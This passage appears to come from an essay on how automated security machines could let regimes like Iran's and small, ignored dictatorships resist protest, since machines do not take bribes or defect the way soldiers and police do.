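Regimes like Iran's, with strong enemies and neglected machines, would face more danger from outside than before, though mainly to their leaders and armed forces. Regime change was at first one of the American aims in the 2026 war, according to DW's *The checkered history of US regime change operations* (2026). But the Islamic Republic was still in power in July, and protesters in Tehran had gained no control over the cameras that watched them.

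The people with the most to lose live under small dictatorships that no great power cares about. If such a regime buys decent machines from a supplier that doesn't care how they are used, and keeps their software updated, these people lose most of the help they once got when soldiers and police took bribes or defected. The governments that could still hack the machines would have no particular reason to try.
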